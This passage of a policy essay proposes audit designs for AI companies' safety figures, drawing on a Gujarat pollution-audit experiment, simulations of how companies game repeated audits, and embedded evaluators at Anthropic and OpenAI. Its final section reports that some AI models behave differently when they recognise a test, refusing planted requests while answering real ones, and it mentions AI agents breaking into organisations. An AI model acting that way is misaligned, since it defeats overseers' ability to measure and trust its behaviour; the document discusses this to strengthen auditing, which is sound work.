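Advance notice of audits doesn't explain why the gap between auditors' readings and unannounced back-checks narrowed under the new system. Factories could have run their filters harder on the day of an audit, which would lower even an honest auditor's reading, but they could do this under both systems. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories where they had a fixed fee and faced back-checks, so the narrowing wasn't simply a result of the new system attracting better auditors.

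### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

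The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened a factory with closure or cut off its power in under 10% of cases when inspectors found a reading less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% when the reading was more than ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its audit was accurate.

The size of the improvement depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings would reduce the improvement from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those factories had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

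Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year, and the new system didn't clearly change that. The researchers suspect that especially dirty factories were among those that filed no audit under the old system. Better auditors can't correct a report that a company never files, so a regulator also needs a complete list of the companies required to file.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per factory and brings $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, especially about how much damage the pollution does.

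### What the experiment can't separate

Each factory got either the whole new system or none of it, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment, the fixed fee or the back-checks contributed. The sample was too small to test each part alone.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with some back-checks. Without checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and invent the readings as before. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory work will skip it, even if randomly assigned. I find this convincing as reasoning, but a regulator that adopted only random assignment couldn't cite the 80% reduction as evidence that it would work.

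Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. At that point, auditors under the new system began reporting more pollution, by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports under the old system stayed flat. The timing is consistent with an effect of pay, though something else might have changed at the same time. Auditors of old-system factories also seemed to report more accurately after a recent back-check, perhaps because they realised they could be checked again.

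A 20% rate of back-checks is a stronger deterrent than it sounds. If an auditor invents readings at ten factories and each has a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one invented reading gets checked is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

Auditors might eventually find ways around the system, for instance by colluding with the people who do the back-checks. Two years may have been too short for that to happen.

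Gujarat adopted much of the new system in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, says that the new guidelines require random assignment. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that they also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. According to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that helped fund the study, the board also acted on the recommendation to set auditors' fees in advance.

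### Why more inspections did little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment that the same economists ran with the pollution board at the same time. They doubled the rate at which the board's own inspectors visited some factories and required the extra visits to be random. Those factories complied with pollution limits only slightly more than others did.

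The researchers blame poor targeting. When the board decides where to send inspectors, half of the factories get fewer than one visit a year, and those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections the board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a mathematical model fitted to the experiment, because the board never directly compared the two approaches.

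Random back-checks of auditors worked in one experiment, at least as part of a package, while random inspections of factories did little in the other. These results are compatible. An extra inspection mainly affects the factory inspected, and most factories aren't extreme polluters. An auditor reports on several factories and doesn't know which readings the colleges will repeat, so back-checks can improve even the reports that nobody checks. Random checks are therefore better for verifying reports, and targeted checks for finding the worst offenders. But the board had poor information about which factories were the worst, and honest audits would have helped it choose which to inspect.

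### A simulation of repeated audits

A company that reports on its own safety can change its definitions, sample or timing between reports, whereas the Gujarat auditors reported the same kind of measurement each season and nobody could change what counted as a particulate. Burnat and Davidson simulate how a company might use such changes to game repeated audits over 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act.

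In each round, the company reports a percentage that it wants to be high and the number of cases it is based on. The true value moves up or down a little at random. The company follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Delay | Reports the true value from two rounds earlier |
| Drift | Adds 5 percentage points to the true value in every round |
| Cherry-picking | Produces five defensible estimates and reports the highest |
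| Attrition | When the true value is below 40%, uses 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 5 points |
| Off-audit drift | Reports truthfully in rounds it knows the auditor will check, and adds 5 points in the others |

The auditor follows one of five policies:

- **One audit:** check a single round, halfway through.
- **Periodic:** check every third round.
- **Announced random:** check four rounds drawn at random, and publish the dates beforehand.
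- **Minimum sample:** check every third round, and also flag any checked report based on fewer than 500 cases.
- **Escalation:** check the fifth and ninth rounds, but after finding a gap of more than 4 points, check every later round.

When the auditor checks a round, it learns the true value and flags the report if the reported value differs from it by more than chance would normally produce. The table shows the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged a report, counting a run without any flag as 12.

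| | One audit | Periodic | Announced random | Minimum sample | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-picking | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Auditors caught steady exaggeration at the first check. Cherry-picking took slightly longer to catch because the size of the exaggeration varied, although it averaged 4.5 points under periodic audits. Of the strategies that auditors sometimes flagged, delayed reporting was the hardest to catch, but it gained the company almost nothing because an old value was as likely to be worse than the current one as better. It would help a company whose safety was steadily declining, though.

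The strategies that defeated most or all of the policies avoid detection in two ways. In off-audit drift, the company misreports only in rounds that nobody checks. In attrition, it shrinks the sample until its exaggeration could be due to chance.

### How a small sample hides a distortion

The 95% margin around a reported share *p*, based on *n* cases, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

Suppose the true value is 45% and the company reports 50%.

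| Cases in the report | Margin | Is the 5-point distortion flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | Yes |
| 500 | 4.4 points | Yes |
| 100 | 9.8 points | No |

The 5-point distortion passes an audit with any sample of up to 384 cases. Auditing more often doesn't help, because the auditor could check all 12 rounds and find the same 5-point gap within the same 10-point margin each time.

With a minimum sample size, an auditor can catch this evasion. In the simulation, the auditor flagged attrition at the first check because 100 cases fell short of the required 500. But the same rule flags every honest company with fewer than 500 cases to report, and the simulated auditor couldn't distinguish these companies from ones that had left cases out. A regulator would need some other way to do so.

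Escalation was better at limiting damage than at catching attrition. Against steady drift, the auditor found the gap in the fifth round and checked every later round, leaving four rounds unchecked, compared with eight under periodic audits. Against attrition, the 5-point gap triggered extra checks, but the auditor never formally flagged a report because each gap was within the margin for 100 cases. Against off-audit drift, escalation never began because the company was honest in both scheduled rounds.

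### Keeping the schedule private

Off-audit drift works only if the company knows which rounds the auditor will check. Burnat and Davidson therefore repeated the test with audits in four randomly chosen rounds and kept the schedule secret. On average, a company that exaggerated in every round was flagged after 1.3 rounds, and one that reported honestly only in the four rounds it guessed would be audited was flagged after 2.1. The auditor caught both companies in all 30 runs.

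This is unsurprising, because a company that guesses which four of the 12 rounds will be audited and exaggerates in the other eight escapes only if it picks the right combination out of 495. A private schedule does much less to deter a single well-timed lie. If a company exaggerated only once in six years, perhaps in the report before a stock offering, the chance that one of the four private audits fell on that round would be just one in three.

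Repeated checks also produce false alarms. In simulations of an honest company whose figures contained ordinary sampling error, the auditor wrongly flagged about 5% of the reports it checked. Over four checks, 17–20% of honest companies received at least one flag. A stricter threshold lowered this to at most 6.5%, but periodic audits then took 4.2 rounds to detect cherry-picking instead of 2.7. A regulator could tolerate these errors if it used a flag as a reason to ask questions, but it would accuse many honest companies if it treated one flag as proof of dishonesty.

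All the data are synthetic. The researchers chose the 5-point distortion and the two sample sizes so that the misreporting would escape detection, and didn't fit the model to any real platform. The simulated auditor learns the true value exactly, which no real auditor of rare harms could do, and the company pays no penalty and never changes its strategy after being flagged. The simulation shows which kinds of audit can miss which kinds of misreporting, but not how often companies misreport or how they would respond to a fine.

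### When a published metric still limits harm

Even an auditor who checks every round and every case can be misled if the company can lower its score without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem for a platform that recommends content to children. In its setup, a regulator scores each item with a classifier, averages the scores over everything the platform shows, and caps the average.

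The platform often has several versions of the same content, such as a video with different captions or a hateful post in different words. These equivalent variants do the same harm, but the classifier may score them differently. In one of the paper's examples, four sentences express the same hatred of women with the verbs "hate", "despise", "detest" and "loathe". If the classifier gives one of them a lower score, the platform can show that version more often and report an improvement, although users see as much hatred as before.

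The proposed remedy is to put equivalent variants in a group and give every member the highest score in the group. The platform then gains nothing by switching between versions. The new metric also puts a ceiling on harm. Let *h* be the share of views that go to harmful content, *M* the average score, and *a* the lowest of the harmful groups' scores. Every harmful view now scores at least *a*, so *M* must be at least *a* × *h*. Therefore

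*h* ≤ *M* ÷ *a* + *e*,

where *e* allows for content that the auditor has labelled or grouped wrongly.

The paper's small example has three harmful groups, each with an original and a reworded version, and four harmless items that score between 0.05 and 0.14.

| Harmful group | Original | Reworded | Score for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
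| 3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Suppose the regulator's maximum is 0.20 and the labels contain no errors. If the regulator scores each version separately, the platform can show only the reworded item from group 1. It then passes with an average of 0.15, even though all the content children see is harmful. If the regulator uses group scores, the harmful share can't exceed 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or 23.5%. A platform that maximizes its earnings within the limit shows 7.4% harmful content, well below 23.5%, because harmless items also add to the average.

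Using each group's average score instead of its highest would also remove the benefit of switching versions. But it would be more lenient, and the same platform would show 14.6% harmful content.

Burnat and Davidson repeated the comparison on 500 randomly generated catalogues. The average harmful share was 100% when the regulator scored each version separately and 11.6% when it used group scores. The setup favoured a large gap, because the researchers gave every harmful group a low-scoring version that was also slightly more profitable. The gap was smaller, 47% against 17%, when they used groups from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers, though they invented the scores.

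The guarantee depends on the quality of the groups and the classifier. If the highest score the classifier gives any version of some harmful content is 0.05, the ceiling becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 400%, which rules out nothing. The researchers recommend reporting such groups separately instead of hiding them in an average.

Labelling 95% of items correctly doesn't limit the error term *e* to 5%, because the platform could direct all its views to one of the mislabelled items. The auditor needs a limit on the error for each item, which takes far more work than estimating average agreement between reviewers. The guarantee also doesn't cover new versions outside the published groups, or a platform that persuades the regulator to draw the groups badly. Like the simulation of repeated audits, the paper uses synthetic data, so nobody yet knows how high the ceiling would be for a real platform.

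### Audits with limited access to private data

An auditor may also have to work with deliberately imprecise figures. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can learn much about any one person from them. It limits the total amount of information the auditor may extract, so a more precise figure for one kind of harm leaves less precision for the rest. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a developer that knows how the auditor has divided this allowance and puts its safety work where the audit is most informative.

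In one example, three kinds of harm each start at 1.00, and the auditor considers the first kind three times as important as each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces each harm to 0.84. If the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 and the other two only to 0.95. Compared with equal attention, concentrating lowers harm weighted by importance by about 5% but raises the unweighted total by 3%. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the auditor's weights are right.

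Auditing each harm in proportion to its size isn't always best. If one statistic becomes precise using little of the privacy allowance, the rest may do more good elsewhere. In simulations, an auditor who planned for the developer's response reduced the "observability gap", which is harm weighted by how poorly the audit can detect it. Compared with giving every harm equal attention, planning reduced the gap by 5–14% when all harms were equally important and by 20–44% when they weren't. Planning made little difference under the tightest privacy limit.

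These results also come from synthetic data, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way. In the model, a regulator or trusted service adds the noise. A developer that controlled the noise could obscure whichever figure it least wanted the auditor to see.

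## An audit design for each kind of figure

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once factories no longer chose or paid them and other people repeated some of their measurements. The simulations suggest keeping audit dates private and refusing reports based on too few cases. The designs proposed below combine these lessons with standard statistics. None of the laws described so far requires any of these designs in full.

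### Referral counts

A regulator should first define what counts as one referral. The best choice is probably to count each user who saw at least one crisis referral in a calendar month once, then add up the monthly totals for the year. An operator that showed one person 15 referral cards in a month would then report one referral, the same as an operator that showed one person a single card.

Each operator would also report how many people used the product that month and how many of them its classifier flagged. If the classifier flagged 5,000 users and the operator showed referrals to 3,000, the regulator would know to ask about the other 2,000.

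Outside reviewers, such as trained crisis counsellors, would then read a random sample of the conversations that led to a referral. Operators A and B in the earlier example both reported 2,000 referrals, but 90% of A's went to people at risk, compared with 30% of B's. In a sample of 200 conversations from each operator, reviewers would expect to find about 180 genuine cases at A and 60 at B. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points for A and 6 for B, so reviewers could distinguish the two operators after a few days of reading, even though their reports to California look identical.

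Finding the people an operator missed is harder. Suppose operator B has a million users, including 1,400 people at risk who never saw a referral. A random sample of 1,000 users would probably include only one or two of them. The auditor could instead run a deliberately oversensitive filter over the conversations that produced no referral. If the filter picked out 20,000 users, and reviewers found 50 people at risk in a random 1,000 of them, B would have missed at least about 1,000 people. Since B reached 600, its recall would be at most about 600 ÷ 1,600, or 38%. Allowing for chance, that ceiling could be between 32% and 45%, still far below A's 90%. B's true recall is lower, at 30%, because the filter didn't pick out everyone B missed.

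California's legislature would have to amend SB 243 to add these figures, because operators' reports may include only the information the statute lists.

Reports to outside bodies need similar checks. OpenAI made over 200 police referrals in one quarter, few enough for an auditor to read them all. The auditor could also read a sample of the escalated cases that the company declined to refer. For reports to NCMEC, even a small sample would catch large errors. If investigators had checked a random 100 of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, they would almost certainly have found no more than two genuine ones.

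### Recall

An auditor can estimate recall by sampling real traffic or by planting test cases in it. Sampling shows how the classifier performs on what users actually send, but it is practical only when harm is fairly common. To estimate the number of missed messages to within a fraction *r*, reviewers have to read about

*n* = 3.84 ÷ (*r*² × *q*)

unflagged messages, where *q* is the share of unflagged messages that are harmful. The table shows the sample needed for a margin of plus or minus 25%, and how long one person would take to read it at a message a minute.

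| Share of unflagged messages that are harmful | Messages to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 30,700 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 615,000 | 5 years |
| 0.001% | 6.1 million | 51 years |

The 0.2% rate in the first row matches the earlier example of 1,000,000 messages. In that example, a sample of 2,000 put recall between 44% and 88%, and a sample of 30,700 would narrow the range to about 62–73%. Requests for help with weapons may well occur at a lower rate than any in the table.

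For rare harms, the auditor needs seeded test cases, which are cases whose true answer the auditor knows, placed among real ones to see whether the company's process catches them. The auditor would write new harmful conversations each period, send them through the live product from ordinary-looking accounts on random dates, and then check the company's logs to see which ones it had flagged. If the classifier caught 270 of 300, its recall on those cases would be 90%, with a margin of

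1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) = 3.4 percentage points.

A regulator that expects recall of about 90% can rearrange this formula to find how many cases it needs for a given margin of error.

| Margin | Seeded cases needed |
|---|---|
| ±5 points | 140 |
| ±3 points | 385 |
| ±2 points | 865 |
| ±1 point | 3,460 |

The regulator needs 300 cases for each category it wants to judge separately. If 300 cases in total were split evenly across ten kinds of attack, each kind would have only 30, and a recall of 90% on one kind would have a margin of error of 11 percentage points.

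Seeding tests the classifier at the threshold the company uses in practice, and it can continue all year, whereas a system card describes tests from before a model's release. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap, unnoticed for eleven months, in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Monthly seeded cases would probably have exposed the gap if some had passed through the affected part of the system.

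The 90% applies only to kinds of attack that the auditor thought of. If the same classifier caught 90% of seeded cases but only 67% of harmful messages in a sample of real traffic, users would probably be sending kinds of message the auditor hadn't thought of. The auditor should imitate some of those in the next set. The company might learn to recognise accounts that send only harmful requests, so the auditor's accounts should mostly send ordinary ones.

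Seeding needs precautions. A planted threat could lead a company to send police after an attacker who doesn't exist, so someone outside the team being tested would need to check a sealed list of planted cases before any report left the company. Auditors can't plant real images of child abuse, but NCMEC could add the digital fingerprints of a few harmless pictures to its list of known images, and the auditors could upload those pictures.

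### False-positive rates

Regulators should require companies to report, under separate names, both the false-positive rate as statisticians define it and the share of flags that were wrong. The five companies that reported error rates under the EU's message-scanning law would then have had to calculate each one the same way.

Both figures take little work to audit. Suppose a classifier has screened a million messages and flagged 5,000. An auditor checks 400 of the flags at random and finds 80 wrong, or 20%, with a margin of about 4 points. That implies between 800 and 1,200 wrong flags overall. Dividing that number by the roughly 994,000 harmless messages gives a false-positive rate of 0.08–0.12%. One reviewer could read the 400 messages in a day. The auditor has to choose the messages, because the company could pick the most obvious cases.

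A company would publish its false-positive rate next to its recall, both measured at the threshold it uses in live operation. The auditor can measure both in the same test by planting harmless cases along with harmful ones.

A company could still change its threshold between tests, so the auditor also needs a record of every change. If a classifier ran for nine months at a threshold that gave 90% recall and for three months at one that gave 60%, its recall for the year would be about 82.5%, assuming steady traffic. The company should report that average instead of the 90% from its best setting.

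### Incident tallies

An auditor can check an incident tally against a list from an independent source. Suppose a company logs 60 incidents in a year, outside investigators find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The company's log contains half of the incidents that the outsiders found. If it also contains half of all the others, the total is

60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120,

and 40 of those incidents appear on neither list. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. With an overlap of only 20, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 90 to 145.

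The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, both lists tend to include the same conspicuous incidents, which makes the estimate too low. This table shows how 320 incidents could produce the same two lists.

| | True number | In company's log | Found by outsiders | On both lists | Two-source estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
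| Conspicuous incidents | 32 | 24 | 24 | 18 | 32 |
| Quiet incidents | 288 | 36 | 16 | 2 | 288 |
| **All incidents together** | **320** | **60** | **40** | **20** | **120** |

Here the log holds 19% of incidents, although the combined estimate implies that it holds half. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for quiet incidents depends on only two matches, and a third match would cut that estimate from 288 to 192. When both sources are more likely to record conspicuous incidents, a regulator should treat the combined estimate as a probable minimum. The estimate would be too high if the two sources covered different places. For example, if the company searched only its test environments and the outsiders searched only public websites, few incidents would appear on both lists.

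A company could also defeat the method by waiting until the outsiders published their list, then adding the 20 incidents it had missed from that list to its own log. The log would then contain 80 incidents, including all 40 that the outsiders found. The estimate would be 80 × 40 ÷ 40 = 80, and the log would look complete. To prevent this, the company should have to file a dated copy of its log with the regulator before the outsiders publish.

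For incidents that affect the outside world, the second list could come from organisations that AI agents have broken into, researchers such as those who found the wiki edits, and the public reports that California already accepts. None of these sources can reveal failures that stay inside the company, so an outside team would have to search the company's own records for those.

OpenAI plans to allow something close to this. According to its announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR will set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. If METR also published how many of its findings OpenAI had already recorded, readers could make a two-source estimate.

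### Rules for all four figures

Companies should file their definitions, counting units and sampling methods with the regulator before the reporting period starts. A company that has to change a definition partway through should report its figures under both versions for a year, so that readers can separate the effect of the new definition from a change in safety.

Companies should also register each test they intend to publish before running it, and then report every run. Suppose a classifier's true recall is 90% and the company tests it on eight similar sets of 300 prompts. On average, the best of the eight results will be about 92.5% through luck alone. Reporting every experiment during development would overwhelm readers, so the rule should cover only registered tests and all tests of the released version.

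Companies would also have to run a minimum set of tests. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to assess risks less rigorously, or not at all, if it must report only when it assesses a risk and the law sets no minimum for the assessment.

All of these checks require records, so a company should keep every flag, referral and threshold change for perhaps two years, along with a random sample of ordinary conversations large enough for the audit. It could delete the remaining conversations on its usual schedule.

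The regulator should assign each company an auditor at random from an approved list and pay the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the auditor's judgements. Duflo and colleagues tested these measures in Gujarat, but only in combination. The regulator could also fund the pool by charging companies in proportion to their revenue, though the experiment didn't test this.

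Finally, the law should protect staff who tell an auditor in good faith that a figure is misleading, even if the figure has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. This protection should cover private conversations with auditors. If a company has run eight tests and published one, its employees may be the only people who know about the other seven. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

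### Who audits AI companies in late 2026

Several outside groups now work inside AI companies, mostly to assess the risks from advanced models rather than to check published figures. Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and is also working with the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

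| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can withhold findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no payment | OpenAI can ask for redactions |
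| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Apparently a matter for each contract |
| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Federal government | Presumably the federal government | Depends on the final text |
| Design proposed above | Regulator, at random | A pool funded by companies | Only the regulator, and never the audited figure |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the principle that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts substantial free use of those companies' models, which it would otherwise have to buy, so it isn't entirely independent of them.

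METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show why an auditor needs to see the private version of a document. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two seemed plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

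In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In its October review of the report's claims about misalignment, METR accepted as a best guess that the risk was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

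METR could show less of its evidence when it estimated for itself how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

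Such heavy redaction is avoidable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information mattered to its conclusions except where noted. Companies would also have a weaker case for redacting the figures discussed here, because a classifier's recall reveals little about how to train a better model.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says its access isn't comparable. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests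 OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased at the time, so a similar rule could keep the public from seeing findings about a model like it. A regulator should at least receive the full report.

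Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. NPR reported that Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who hasn't been pre-approved by the company. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

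Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, considers this closer to contract work than to an independent audit.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic describes the accord as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". But the companies do the hiring, so the accord leaves in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

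When Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture, it acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be a better way to pay for audits, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

Congress could change who picks the auditors. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards. None had become law by 4 December. Even a strong pre-release approval system wouldn't necessarily include checks on a yearly count of crisis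 referrals, so lawmakers would need to mention such figures explicitly.

### Privacy and dangerous details

Nearly all of the 30,700 unflagged messages in the recall example would come from people who had done nothing unusual and would not know that outsiders were reading their messages. An auditor can limit the intrusion by reading on the company's premises, with names removed, and keeping only its verdicts. Health departments already accept a comparable intrusion when auditors read patients' charts to check infection reports. The regulator should prefer seeded cases where they would work equally well, because they involve no real users.

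Asking users for consent would be more respectful, but it would distort the sample. People planning something harmful would be more likely to refuse, so the auditor would find fewer missed messages and overestimate recall.

Regulators can also add random noise to the published totals. Burnat and Davidson cite the 2020 US census, which released its statistics under a fixed overall privacy limit, as a precedent. Noise of 20 or so would hardly affect a count of 2,000 referrals, but it would overwhelm a small app's count of 12.

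Companies will object that auditors could leak the details of a weak safeguard. METR, which already handles material this sensitive, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved have access, and they refer to the work by codename. Auditors could protect seeded weapons prompts and recall by type of weapon the same way, and publish only overall recall with its margin of error.

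### Cost and the supply of auditors

Audits would burden small firms more than large ones, because the sample needed for a given margin of error barely depends on how many users a company has. Suppose two reviewers each spend five minutes on every conversation and each cost $150 an hour. Checking 200 crisis referrals would cost $5,000. Checking the 1,000 conversations from the search for missed users as well would bring the total to $30,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could be a serious expense for a three-person start-up.

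Exempting small operators altogether would be a mistake, because a small companion app can have many vulnerable users. A regulator could check every operator's referrals each year but search for missed users at only a random third of the small operators. The common pool would also help, since a small operator would pay in proportion to its revenue rather than the cost of its own audit.

The shortage of qualified auditors is harder to solve. METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One person would need roughly half a year to do that work, which covered one question at one company. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according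 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude in their report for the Carnegie Endowment that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI companies.

Much of the new money for training auditors comes from the industry. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building auditing capacity. If most auditors came to depend on a few AI companies for their income, assigning them at random would do less to make them independent.

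Much of the proposed audit work doesn't require AI experts. Crisis counsellors can judge whether a user was at risk, and statisticians can draw the samples and check the arithmetic. A regulator could therefore begin with referral counts and false-positive rates, and reserve scarce AI experts for writing weapons test cases and searching for unreported incidents.

### Models that recognise tests

Some AI models behave differently when they suspect that someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this among the reasons for not relying on tests of a finished model. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour.

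This objection affects the four figures differently. A simple classifier that scores messages would not score them differently because an auditor sent them, although it may do better on test prompts that resemble its training data. A model that can recognise a test might refuse a planted request and answer a similar one from a real user. Combining the model's refusals with the classifier's blocks, as some companies do, would then make the safeguards look better than they are. The auditor could reduce this risk by closely imitating real messages and reporting the classifier's blocks separately.

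The auditor could also compare the model's responses to planted requests with its responses to similar ones in the random sample of real traffic. If the model refused 99% of the planted requests and 80% of the real ones, the auditor should suspect that it had recognised the test. The gap could also arise because the real requests were harder to recognise as harmful. For the rarest harms, the sample may contain no real requests to compare.

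Referral counts and incident tallies are less vulnerable to a model recognising that it's being tested, because they record what happened in actual use. But Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor who saw only the released product would miss such incidents even if the model never recognised a test, so the search for unreported incidents has to include the company's internal records.
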